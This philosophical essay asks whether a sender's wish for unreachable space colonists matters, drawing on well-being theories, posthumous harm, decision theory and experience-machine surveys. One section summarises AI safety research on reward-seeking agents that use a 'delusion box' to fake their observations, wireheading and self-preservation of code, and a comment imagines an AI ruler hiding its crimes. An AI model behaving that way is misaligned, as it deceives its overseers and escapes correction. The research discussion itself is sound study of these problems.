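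Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, tries to combine hedonism with its main rival, the theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants. He takes pleasure to be the *subjective* satisfaction of desire, which means roughly that a person wants something and believes she has it. On this view, a sender who believes the colonists are alive gets the same benefit whether or not her belief is true. This can explain why she feels glad but not why she bought the valve, since she wanted the colonists to live and would not have been content merely to believe it.

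### The elephants nobody will visit again

The contact view got its clearest defence in an exchange on LessWrong about elephants. It began with the thought that losing a species' last thousand members is worse than losing a thousand out of a million. One participant asked how much people would pay to save the last thousand elephants on Earth in each of four situations:

- a million more elephants live on a planet that we can never reach or hear from;
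- there are no other elephants anywhere;
- the universe is infinite, and now and then an elephant forms by chance, at unimaginably large distances from the next;
- elephants exist in other branches of a quantum multiverse.

If scarcity makes the elephants on Earth more valuable, their value should depend on obscure facts about cosmology. One person replied that this suggests it is absurd to value things in other universes or outside one's *light cone*, the region with which one can exchange signals. Somebody then asked whether things abruptly stop mattering as they leave the light cone. The answer was that it seems natural to weight them by how much one expects to be able to interact with them.

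A participant called bgaesop refused to engage with the story. He compared the distant elephants to elephants in a novel and suspected that the story was an attempt to manipulate him. Raemon asked him to imagine instead that he had achieved his most pressing goals, studied cosmology for himself and concluded that the elephants most likely exist. This is a fair answer, because elephants in a novel feel nothing, so the comparison supports doubt about whether the distant elephants exist but not indifference if they do. Another participant thought that such puzzles could wait until somebody knew that much cosmology, but the sender has to choose a valve before the launch.

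The exchange also conflated whether the distant elephants' lives matter with whether their existence makes the elephants on Earth matter less. One participant, who would have paid the same amount in all four situations, would also have paid that amount if the million extra elephants lived in an underground bunker on another planet in our solar system, and said that a video feed from the bunker would make no difference. That answer does not show that the distant elephants are worthless, because a person who thinks every elephant's suffering counts equally, however many others there are, would also pay the same each time, and would pay again to help the distant ones if she could.

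KatjaGrace gives the name *normative reductionism* to the assumption behind this answer, that the value of a whole history of the world comes from the values of its parts. If those values simply add up, the difference between the sender's two worlds is

V(colonists live) − V(colonists die) = v(living colony) − v(dead colony),

because everything at home is the same in both and cancels out. To get a difference of zero, the contact view has to multiply the colony's value by a weight *w* that falls to zero when the ship crosses the horizon.

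Such weights can have repugnant results. Suppose a governor is going to have 100 prisoners tortured for a year, either at home or on a ship beyond the horizon. This counts as 100 years of torture at home, where *w* is 1, but as nothing beyond the horizon, where *w* is 0, so the governor ought to pay for the ship. Likewise, someone leaving Earth for good would have to care less and less about the elephants there as her ship gathered speed.

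A defender could fix the weights when the decision is made, so that anyone within reach at that moment counts fully for the rest of their life. The governor then can't make the torture matter less by moving it. But the colonists also count fully, because they are still on the launch pad when the sender chooses the valve. This version leaves out only people born after the crossing.

### What could justify a limit at contact?

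"Interact" may mean that I can affect something, that it can affect me, or both. We have good reason to pay less attention to what we can't affect, because none of our choices will help. But the sender can affect the colonists by choosing the valve. To exclude them, the contact view has to require that they be able to affect her in return. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* accepts this requirement, explaining that you don't care about a photon once it leaves your light cone because it will never affect you or any event that affects you.

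If a return effect matters because of what the sender would experience, the contact view depends on the own-experience view. If the mere possibility of an effect is enough, it is hard to see what that possibility contributes. The sceptic in the daughter thread would have paid a dollar to rescue a tortured stranger, though she would probably never hear of the stranger again. Suppose she never does. The dollar does the stranger as much good as it would if news had been impossible, and the sceptic's own life is the same in both cases.

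A better reason for this view is reciprocity. Rules of fairness may exist because people who can help and hurt each other all gain by following them. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we would, strictly speaking, owe them no justice. The colonists are in a similar position once they cross the horizon, since they can neither repay the sender nor punish her. But Hume added that the laws of humanity would still require us to treat such creatures gently. So even if the colonists can demand less of the sender because they cannot reciprocate, that gives her no reason to stop wishing them well.

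The lack of feedback is a more practical worry. A person who sends food to a neighbour can see whether he eats it, and can send something else if he doesn't. Someone who sends help to the colonists can never learn from her mistakes in this way, so she may reasonably prefer to help people nearby when she expects to do them the same amount of good. The lack of feedback makes her help less likely to work, but it doesn't make the colonists' lives less valuable.

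Another comment under *Belief in the Implied Invisible* argues that the contact view would also undermine prudence. The person who saves money today will never hear from the person who spends it in thirty years, since no signals travel back in time. The comment compares hunger, which leads us to "manufacture" a future self who has eaten, with compassion, which leads us to produce another person who feels well. A contact theorist can answer that she will become the later self and have its experiences. This is true, but it relies on identity instead of contact, so she needs a reason to care about her future self that does not also apply to her daughter.

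In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, Dagon took a milder position. He allowed that people often have preferences about things they could never perceive, and called such preferences "harmless (but silly)", adding that he likes silly things. He also claimed that a person's utility can't differ unless she can perceive a difference. Gurkenglas pointed out that an AI ruler that judged its citizens' preferences this way might hide its past crimes, reasoning that they could no longer make anybody worse off once all the evidence was gone. Dagon agreed that crimes hidden this completely could no longer make anybody worse off.

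Gjm thought that Dagon was using "utility" to mean something like happiness. He imagined an attacker who would either shoot him, or shoot him and then murder a million other people. Gjm would accept a slap in the face first to save the million, though he would be dead before he could notice any difference. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, wrote that economists apply "utility" to rankings of whole worlds. Dagon maintained that a preference about something undetectable has no impact, and Finnveden ended the exchange by saying he didn't see why such preferences were any sillier than others. If Dagon meant no impact on the person who has the preference, he may be right about her happiness, but the murders could still matter to her, and taking the slap need not be silly.

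### Parfit's stranger

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate wanting something from benefiting from it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard example. Parfit meets a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge. The *unrestricted desire theory* holds that a person benefits whenever anything he wants comes about, so it implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit found this implausible and rejected the theory.

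He did not reject the desire. A kind person wants strangers to recover, and nobody thinks she should stop wanting this because their recovery does her no good. Greaves and Lederman (2016) draw the same distinction for gifts to charity in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. The preferences that lead a person to donate don't seem to be about things that contribute to her own well-being, so they conclude that a preference theory of well-being should count only self-regarding preferences. The sender can accept this and still buy the valve, because she isn't buying it to benefit herself.

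Philosophers have tried several ways to separate the desires that affect a person's well-being from those that don't. As Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Parfit counted only desires about one's own life. In 1980, Mark Overvold had proposed a stricter rule, counting only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a given time only if the person exists at that time. A desire to climb a mountain passes this test, because a person has to exist to climb it. The sender's hope that the colonists will live doesn't pass, because they can live whether or not the sender does.

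Overvold was worried about self-sacrifice. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) discusses a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go on to have happy lives. If whatever a well-informed person most wants is best for him, the father did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. Overvold thought this absurd, and he avoided it by not counting the father's desire for his sons' education toward what was best for the father.

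Heathwood answers that we can count every desire if we judge each life the father could lead by its total, adding the desires he would satisfy in it and subtracting those he would frustrate, rather than by which life he prefers at the moment of choice. If he lives, he has decades in which to get things he wants, so he gives up a great deal by dying, even though dying is what he most wants.

The sender's purchase works the same way. Suppose her wish for the colonists has a strength of 50, the better valve would hold and the old one would fail. The money would otherwise buy her small treats for twenty years. The treats would satisfy desires with a total strength of 6 each year, but she would have those desires only if she could afford the treats. By Lukas's rule, a satisfied desire adds its strength to the value of her life and a frustrated one subtracts it.

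| | All desires count | Only desires about her own life count |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the valve | 50 | 0 |
| She keeps the money | 120 − 50 = 70 | 120 |
| What buying costs her | 20 | 120 |

If she buys the valve, she makes a sacrifice on either theory. The sacrifice is larger on the restricted theory, so she is more generous on that theory, but that doesn't make her choice a mistake.

Restrictions also have trouble with ordinary cases. Heathwood gives the example of a fan who wants nothing more tonight than for her team to win. When it does, something seems to have gone well for her, though her desire was about the team. Lukas adds that any desire can be reworded as one about a person's own life. Instead of wanting the stranger to recover, Parfit could want to live in a world where the stranger recovers, and that change in wording should not make the desire count. Lukas therefore accepts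 that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. He stresses that the good consists of Parfit wanting the recovery and the recovery happening, and that it may be small, since its value depends on how much Parfit wanted it.

James Griffin suggested a compromise based on central aims. He wanted a stranger on a train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prosperity was one of his central aims, which determine how successful his life is. T. M. Scanlon made a similar point about the chemistry of a distant star, which normally doesn't affect anyone's well-being but may matter to an astronomer who has spent her life on a theory about it. On this approach, the ship's safe arrival benefits the woman who devoted her career to sending it, but not a passer-by who merely hopes it arrives. Lukas replies that it is hard to say what makes something a central aim. It can't just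 be the strength of the desire, because he intensely wants the Earth to stay in its orbit, and that is not one of his aims in life.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is also aware of what she wanted. On this view, Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears of. The sender's case is less clear, because she has no news of the colonists but has good reason to believe that they are alive. Their survival benefits her if a true and well-founded belief counts as awareness, but not if awareness requires perception or news.

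### Harm after death

If events that a person never learns about can harm her, perhaps events after her death can too. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg describes a woman who gives thirty years of her life to an institution she founded. A month before she dies, it collapses and she falls into public disgrace, but her friends hide this from her. Feinberg thinks the collapse harms her. Now suppose the collapse comes two months later, a month after her death. Her experiences are the same in both versions, so anyone who thinks the earlier collapse harmed her needs a reason to treat the later one differently.

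Epicurus gave a reason for this view when he argued that death has not come while we exist, and that once it has come we no longer exist. A harm needs somebody to suffer it and a time when they suffer it, and after Judy's death there seems to be neither. Nagel replied in "Death" that some misfortunes have no definite time. He also thought it could be a misfortune for a dead man if his executors ignored his will.

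George Pitcher gave a more exact answer in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984). He distinguished the dead person as she is now, who is dust and can't be harmed, from the living person she once was. The later event harms the living person without causing anything in the past. Pitcher, writing during Ronald Reagan's presidency, gave the example that if the world blew up under the next president, Reagan would already have been the second-to-last president while he was in office. The explosion would make this true without changing any event in Reagan's presidency. In the same way, the collapse of Judy's institution makes it true that she was working for a doomed cause all along. Feinberg adopted this account.

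Hedonists think posthumous harm is impossible, and they count it in favour of the experience requirement that they can explain why. Their opponents can explain it too, by holding that only events within a person's lifetime can be good or bad for her in themselves. This rule would still allow the earlier collapse to harm Judy. Overvold's restriction also excludes posthumous harm, but Parfit accepted it. Parfit imagines being an exile who will never hear from his children again. He tried to give them a good start, but their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made as a parent. He wanted to be a successful parent, so on his account this is bad for him even though he never finds out. The sender is in much the same position as the exile. By Parfit's reasoning, it is bad for her if the colonists die because she chose a cheap valve, but it may not be bad for her if a meteor kills them.

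The colony seems an easier case than Judy's if the sender is still alive when the valve fails, because then there is somebody to harm. But relativity does not fix whether her death or the failure came first, because the colony is beyond the horizon and no light signal can pass between the two events in either direction. Observers moving at different speeds can put them in different orders. Cosmologists have a standard way of assigning dates across the universe, based on the average motion of matter, but it would be strange if whether she was harmed depended on that convention. Anyone who accepts unnoticed harms during life but denies them after death needs a sharp line between the two, and for the colony there may not be one. Hedonists and Pitcher avoid this problem because neither makes the harm depend on the order of the two events.

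### Other people who could honour her wish

Suppose the sender pays an engineer to fit the better valve, but he fits the old one, keeps the money, and lies well enough that she never finds out. The own-experience view implies that he has done nothing to her that should concern her.

The engineer's main reason to fit the better valve is that the colonists' lives depend on it. This gives him as much reason to fit it as she had to pay for it, whether or not their survival does her any good. He also promised to fit it. Many people think a promise binds even when the other person will never learn that it was broken, and deathbed promises would be pointless otherwise. A hedonistic utilitarian can accept a rule of keeping such promises because people live more happily when they can rely on each other, but will find it harder to explain why the engineer shouldn't secretly break his promise when that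 would prevent more pain than it causes.

To find out whether her wish matters for her own sake, we need a case where nobody else's welfare depends on it. Suppose she asks the engineer to engrave her late husband's name on the inside of a sealed panel, where no colonist will ever see it. If the engineer leaves it out, nobody's experience changes, so hedonists see no direct harm to anyone. According to Lukas, she has lost something, because she wanted the name there and it isn't. The contact view oddly implies that the missing name can matter to her while the panel is still on the launch pad, but not once the ship has crossed the horizon.

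## How a preference about unobservable states guides choice

The sender's wish can help the colonists only if it changes what she does while she can still affect the ship. The standard theory of rational choice allows for this. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) describes the theory as giving a person a utility function over outcomes and a probability for each state of the world. In the simplest case, she acts rationally if she maximizes expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a *state* settles everything relevant that the person is unsure about, a *consequence* is what she may end up with, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. Savage thought of consequences as states of the person, but he allowed them to include the well-being of others, which here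 would cover the colonists. His theory doesn't require that she ever learn which consequence she got.

### Two utility functions

Let w be a complete possible world, and let O(w) be everything the sender observes in it. A *world-based preference* gives each world a value U(w), and any two worlds may differ in value. An *observation-based preference* ranks only her own sequences of observations, so the value it gives a world has the form

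V(w) = f(O(w)).

If O(w₁) = O(w₂), then V(w₁) = V(w₂), whatever the function f is. Two worlds that are observationally identical for her must therefore have the same value. In either case, she ranks an act *a* by its expected utility, which for the world-based preference is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) U(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds.

Suppose the ship carries 1,000 people. Proper life support costs 10 units more than a cheap version, which has a 50% chance of failing after the crossing and killing everyone. People at home receive the same signals in every case. The world-based sender values each life at 1 unit, and both senders mind losing the 10 units.

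| | Cheap version would fail (½) | Cheap version would hold (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-based, buys proper | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| World-based, buys cheap | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Observation-based, buys proper | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Observation-based, buys cheap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The world-based sender gains 490 by paying, and the observation-based sender loses 10, although they agree about all the probabilities. The observation-based sender can admit that the cheap version will lose 500 lives on average, but f does not include those lives.

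The result holds even if the sender values a distant life less than a near one. If each colonist's life counts for v units, giving up 10 units is worthwhile whenever 1,000 × ½ × v is more than 10, which means v is more than 0.02. A sender who values a colonist's life at a twentieth of a neighbour's would still give up the 10 units.

Suppose the sender can also buy a pill for 1 unit that makes her believe the proper supplies are on board. This belief gives her 20 units of comfort, which she would also get if she really bought them. If feelings count among her observations, the observation-based sender gets 10 from the proper supplies and 19 from the pill, so she takes the pill and buys the cheap version. The world-based sender gets 1,010 from the proper supplies and 519 from the pill, so she buys the proper supplies.

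These figures use the probabilities she has when she chooses. After taking the pill, she would be sure that all 1,000 people were safe. If she scored the pill by that later belief, it would seem to be worth 1,019, more than the proper supplies. A world-based preference therefore leads her to reject the pill only if she judges each option by what she believes before taking it.

### The time in which she can act

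A commenter under *Belief in the Implied Invisible* pointed out that the sender can affect the colonists now, although they can never affect her later. She can choose the supplies before the launch and radio advice about repairs for a while afterwards. Once the last message that could reach the ship has left, nothing she does can change the colonists' chance of survival. If she bought the cheap version, their lives contribute 500 to the expected utility of every remaining option, so they don't affect which option is best.

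### What remains when no act can help

Economists who use *revealed-preference theory* infer people's preferences from their choices. Dietrich and List separate two theses that often go by this name. The epistemological thesis is that choices are the only evidence economists may use. The ontological thesis is that economists should take only choices and patterns of choice to be real, and treat preferences as a convenient way of describing them.

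On the ontological thesis, it is hard to say whether the sender still has her preference after the last message. Suppose that on one theory she still wants the colonists to live, and on another she has stopped caring. Both theories predict the same choices about the ship from then on. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended a "mindless economics" in 2008, held that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List compare this view with the Vienna Circle's approach to language. The positivist worry did not succeed against the claim that the colonists are alive, but it now applies to the claim that the sender wants them to be alive.

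A behaviourist could reply that she would still send spare parts if she could. But the laws of physics rule out giving her that choice, and nobody at home could settle a bet on the outcome. The best behavioural evidence would be how she equips a second ship. If she pays for proper life support again, she probably has a lasting concern for people in the colonists' position, although this does not strictly show that she still cares about the first crew.

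Dietrich and List deny that choices are the only evidence of preferences. People also say what they want, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi listed expressions of satisfaction alongside choices as signs of utility. Dietrich and List also call it a fallacy to infer that something does not exist because nobody can observe it. Their argument has three premises. The best economic theories posit functions that play the role of beliefs and preferences. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that what their best theories posit is real, as physicists do with electrons. Economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences as real mental states, a position called *mentalism*.

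But Dietrich and List also say that a preference's role is to motivate action, and the sender's preference about the first ship can no longer motivate anything. The natural reply is that a mental state can have a role even when it has no chance to play it, as brakes do in a parked car. The sender's preference would still move her to act if she could help, and it explains why she is sad when she thinks the supplies may have failed, which supports the claim that she still has it. Whether the preference is reasonable is a separate question, because mentalism applies equally to foolish preferences.

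### One choice, several explanations

Even before the launch, her choice does not fully reveal her reason for it. Dietrich and List illustrate this with Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone explains both choices, but he may be avoiding the largest apple out of politeness, or because he wants his hosts' approval. An observer who sees only which apples he takes cannot tell which reason he has.

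The sender may buy the proper supplies for the colonists' sake, for peace of mind, or because she likes to think of herself as generous. The pill helps to rule out peace of mind. To test the third motive, someone could offer to pay for the proper supplies if she does not. If she cares only about the colonists, she should accept and keep her 10 units, but if she wants to be the one who gives, she may insist on paying.

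There is one rival explanation that no choice of this kind can eliminate. She remembers which system she bought, so her records differ between the two purchases. An observation-based preference could give 990 to any life in which she remembers buying the proper system and 500 to any life in which she remembers buying the cheap one. It still gives the same value to the world where the cheap system fails and the world where it holds, as it must, but it leads her to pay. In general, we can give each complete record of her actions and observations the average value of the worlds compatible with it:

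u(h) = Σ P(w | h) U(w),

where h is the record. An agent who maximizes this u makes the same choices as one who maximizes U, provided that the probabilities stay fixed.

The two agents can choose differently if the sender discovers an error in her reasoning. Suppose she rechecks her arithmetic and finds that the cheap system would fail only once in 1,000 launches. The proper system now saves one life on average for 10 units, so the world-based sender should switch to the cheap one. A sender who follows the old list of values still assigns 990 to the memory of buying the proper system and 500 to the memory of buying the cheap one, so she keeps buying the proper system. Mentalists therefore have a reason to distinguish the two agents, who differ in why they value the purchase and in how they respond to mistakes.

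### Agents that control their own observations

Researchers who study idealized artificial agents have to make this distinction explicit, because they write down the utility function themselves. Many start from AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI predicts its environment by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions that maximize its expected reward. Its reward is part of its observations, so its preference is observation-based.

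In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered four such agents, each with a *delusion box*, a device that changes the agent's observations before the agent receives them. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action.

- The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward. It sets the box to report the maximum reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants a certain pattern of observations. It uses the box to produce the pattern when this is quicker than achieving the goal outside.
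- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It uses the box to make its observations easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It will not use the box consistently, because the box hides the complicated environment it wants to learn about.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the agent might get full reward if there is no box. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

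P > 1/(2 − r).

If a reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it will use the delusion box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau note that this agent can still receive true information about the world along with the false reward. A reward-seeking sender could read an accurate report that the colonists were dead and still be content, as long as its reward signal stayed at the maximum.

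An agent with a delusion box may still have to care about its surroundings as a means to its goals. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because only a change to that code can end its supply of reward. They present most of these results as "statements" with "arguments", and do not claim to have proved them all. Their result about the knowledge-seeking agent applies only to a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

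*Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes world-based preferences, which concern what happens in the world, from valuing information, which concerns what the agent finds out. A sender who valued only knowledge would have no reason to buy the proper life support, because she would learn nothing about the colonists' fate whichever system she chose.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in 2011. His *value learner* starts with many possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities as its history of actions and observations grows. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online post about the proposal, explains how it chooses. It considers every possible future history, works out how probable each utility function would be after that history, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

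value of a = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h).

In the post's example, a drone can bring you a sandwich at home or at work, and it has to judge each trip by what it will have reason to value after making it. An agent that chooses this way might steer towards a future in which it values something easy to achieve. The post argues that value learning still rules out at least the traditional form of *wireheading*, in which an agent triggers its own reward, because the rule for updating the utility functions is an abstract part of the agent's definition and no physical switch changes it.

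Dewey's proposal does not guarantee a preference about unseen colonists. Its utility functions still score histories of the agent's own actions and observations, so a value learner can serve the colonists only as a sender who assigns values to her memories can. It would have to learn to value the record of buying the proper supplies above the record of buying the cheap ones. Whether it learns this depends on the updating rule, which someone has to choose.

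### Utility computed from a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts with the everyday example of Hibbard's dogs, which are out of his sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He wants them to be happy, and he judges how they are doing from the model of the world he has built from earlier observations.

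His artificial agent works in the same way. First it learns a model q of its environment from its history h. Then it calculates utility from z, the history of the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

If h records the purchase of the cheap life support and z includes whether the colonists live, the sum (leaving out costs) is ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0 = 500. A list of values for her memories could contain the same number, but Hibbard's agent derives it from a model and can recalculate it when the model improves. The history also includes the agent's own actions, so if the agent takes the pill, its model can reflect that the resulting confidence is not evidence about the supplies.

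Hibbard proves that one simple agent will not choose a delusion box, which would replace its observations with invented ones. The agent sees two of the three true-or-false variables in its environment, and gets 1 point whenever its action matches the third. Using the model, it can work out the third from the others, but about once in 100 steps a random change breaks the pattern. With the box on, the agent would lose track of the third variable and score less. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that may change at random on every fourth step. It predicts three steps in four correctly and half of the rest, for an average of 0.875. With the box always on, its average falls to 0.5.

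These proofs assume that the agent has learned the right model, which Hibbard argues is very likely in the first example. He acknowledges that he shows the result by examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

This explanation applies only partly to the sender. Hibbard's first agent never sees the third variable directly, but the variable affects what the agent sees one step later. The colonists' fate never affects anything the sender sees. Before the launch, she should still refuse to let the pill replace the supplies, because colonists would die. After the last message, false confidence about the colonists can no longer affect any choice that could help them, so even a world-based sender may take the pill for comfort if it has no other bad effects. Refusing it at that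 point would show that she values the truth for its own sake.

Hibbard also proves that an agent will not replace its own utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or alter its program, and that it makes changes only if they are strict improvements. Before buying the supplies, a world-based sender has a similar reason to refuse a treatment that would make her stop caring about the colonists, because she would then choose the cheap version. After the last message, losing her concern would make no difference to the colonists. If losing it didn't benefit her either, she would keep her concern under Hibbard's third assumption.

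*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses the general mathematical problem and says it is apparently the first work to rigorously formulate a general class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents. It defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility. It also says its framework includes several earlier proposals, including Hibbard's. Theorists can therefore precisely state a wide range of goals for these agents, but somebody still has to choose the goal and find a way to build an agent that has it.

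*Math for AI safety* describes a theorem that also gives a reason to expect capable agents to have a model of what their utility depends on. The theorem concerns agents that make nearly the best choice under many different changes to their environment. Under certain conditions, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility, and the model is exact if the choices are perfect. The theorem assumes that decisions do not alter the parts of the environment that the agent's utility depends on, so it does not cover the sender's purchase, which affects whether the colonists live.

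### Mistakes she will never discover

A preference about the state of the world helps an agent choose well only to the extent that the agent's model of the world is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Anybody nearby would notice that mistake, but if the sender's engineers have confused the two life-support systems, nobody at home will ever find out, and the engineers may repeat the error on the next 50 ships.

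She can make up for some of this by getting information earlier. Suppose a test before the launch would show for certain whether the cheap system will fail. Half the time she could use the cheap system safely, for a value of 1,000, and half the time she would buy the proper one, for a value of 990. The average is 995, compared with 990 without the test, so she should pay up to 5 units for it. After the last message, she might badly want the same information, but she could no longer use it to help this crew.

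She can also check how wrong her estimates would have to be to change the decision. With 1,000 lives at stake and an extra cost of 10, the proper system is the better choice if it improves the chance of survival by more than one percentage point. She estimates an improvement of 50 points, so even a large error would not change her choice. If she estimated only 1.2 points, a small error could reverse it.

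### When the physics changes

The sender's preference is about people on a ship, but she may one day accept a theory of physics whose basic objects don't include ships or people. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. In the paper's example, an agent that believes in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and no longer knows how to apply its goal.

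An observation-based preference avoids the crisis, because the agent's possible observations stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc still finds this unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change.

He suggests translating the old goal into the new theory. A function φ assigns to each new state a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the old utility function U over those old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, he looks for translations in both directions that make each model match the other as closely as possible, both in the observations it predicts for the agent and in how its states change after each action.

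De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learned that there were five. The best translation from ten runs with random starting points matched the two ends correctly and treated the middle position as about equally likely to be either of the old inner positions. The agent still valued only the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, restricts it to models with finitely many states and says it takes too much computation for large ones.

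The colonists are a harder case than the corridor, because an agent in the corridor can see when it has reached an end, while living and dead colonists give the sender the same observations forever. A translation based only on her observations could swap life and death without losing accuracy. De Blanc's comparison of how states change after each action can prevent this, since buying the proper life support leads only to the state in which the colonists live. But suppose a very simple model contains just those two final states, and a meteor kills everyone with a probability of exactly one half whatever she does. Swapping the two states would then fit equally well. The model would need more detail about what happens aboard the ship, such as people eating and talking in only one of the states, for the translation to recover what she wants.

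## What people choose when they will never learn the result

So far, the case for taking the imaginary sender's wish seriously has relied on readers recognizing that they might share it. Surveys and experiments can show whether real people have such wishes. Many of the philosophical ones ask whether people would plug into Nozick's experience machine.

As Nozick expected, most people refuse to enter the experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey of four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student received one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who got Nozick's own version, 66, or about 84 per cent, preferred to live in reality.

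Many of the students who refused gave reasons that don't require valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent objected to the periodic exits in Nozick's 1974 version, saying something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

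### People who are already in the machine

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a test of the reverse choice, whether to leave a simulated life rather than enter one. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger coming to the door to explain that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and then to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. One group heard nothing about their real life, and 54 per cent chose reality. A second group learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 13 per cent chose reality. A third group learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and they split evenly.

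De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. If it explains why people already in the machine choose to stay, it may also explain why others refuse to enter. De Brigard still defends this explanation, and adds aversion to risk, in the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

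The results may seem to support the title better than they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the outcome of the reversed test, but that was the figure for people who would wake up in prison. When students knew nothing about the life outside, just over half were willing to give up everything familiar for it, which is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure and keeping things the same. The Monaco group's choices are hard for any simple theory to explain, because they could have had both the truth and a more comfortable life, and half still turned it down.

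Each group also had only 24 students, so an even split in one of them is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. In 2011 Basil Smith criticised the small groups and the lack of information on how De Brigard ran the experiment. His main objection was that people would lose their friends and family by unplugging, and that wanting to keep them isn't a bias. He ran his own version on a more varied group in two countries, stressing that people would have to start their lives over in reality. In his version 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's closest version.

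### What is best for Boris

Weijers tried to design a scenario in which familiarity favours neither option. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and respondents say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 per cent chose the machine.

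Only part of the difference between this result and the 16 per cent who would plug into Nozick's machine comes from the status quo. In the workshop slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 percentage points to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to the even split in Boris's past. In an earlier run in 2011, that last step made the same difference. The machine got 75 of 124 votes when Boris had already lived in both the machine and reality, and 45 of 93 when he had not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction about one time in twenty.

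The story also gives Boris far more pleasure in the machine. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that a person could value reality and still send him into it, if she thought the extra pleasure was worth more. So Rowland rewrote the story to make Boris equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

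People taking the survey could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study, but that seems too harsh. Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If everyone had been indifferent and ticked a box at random, a result this lopsided would be practically impossible.

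A better objection is that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version. Even somebody who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose reality for him, in case she is wrong. Philosophers call this the *freebie problem*. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny. In Weijers's version, choosing reality means accepting a much less enjoyable life, and about 45 per cent of his respondents thought Boris should choose it.

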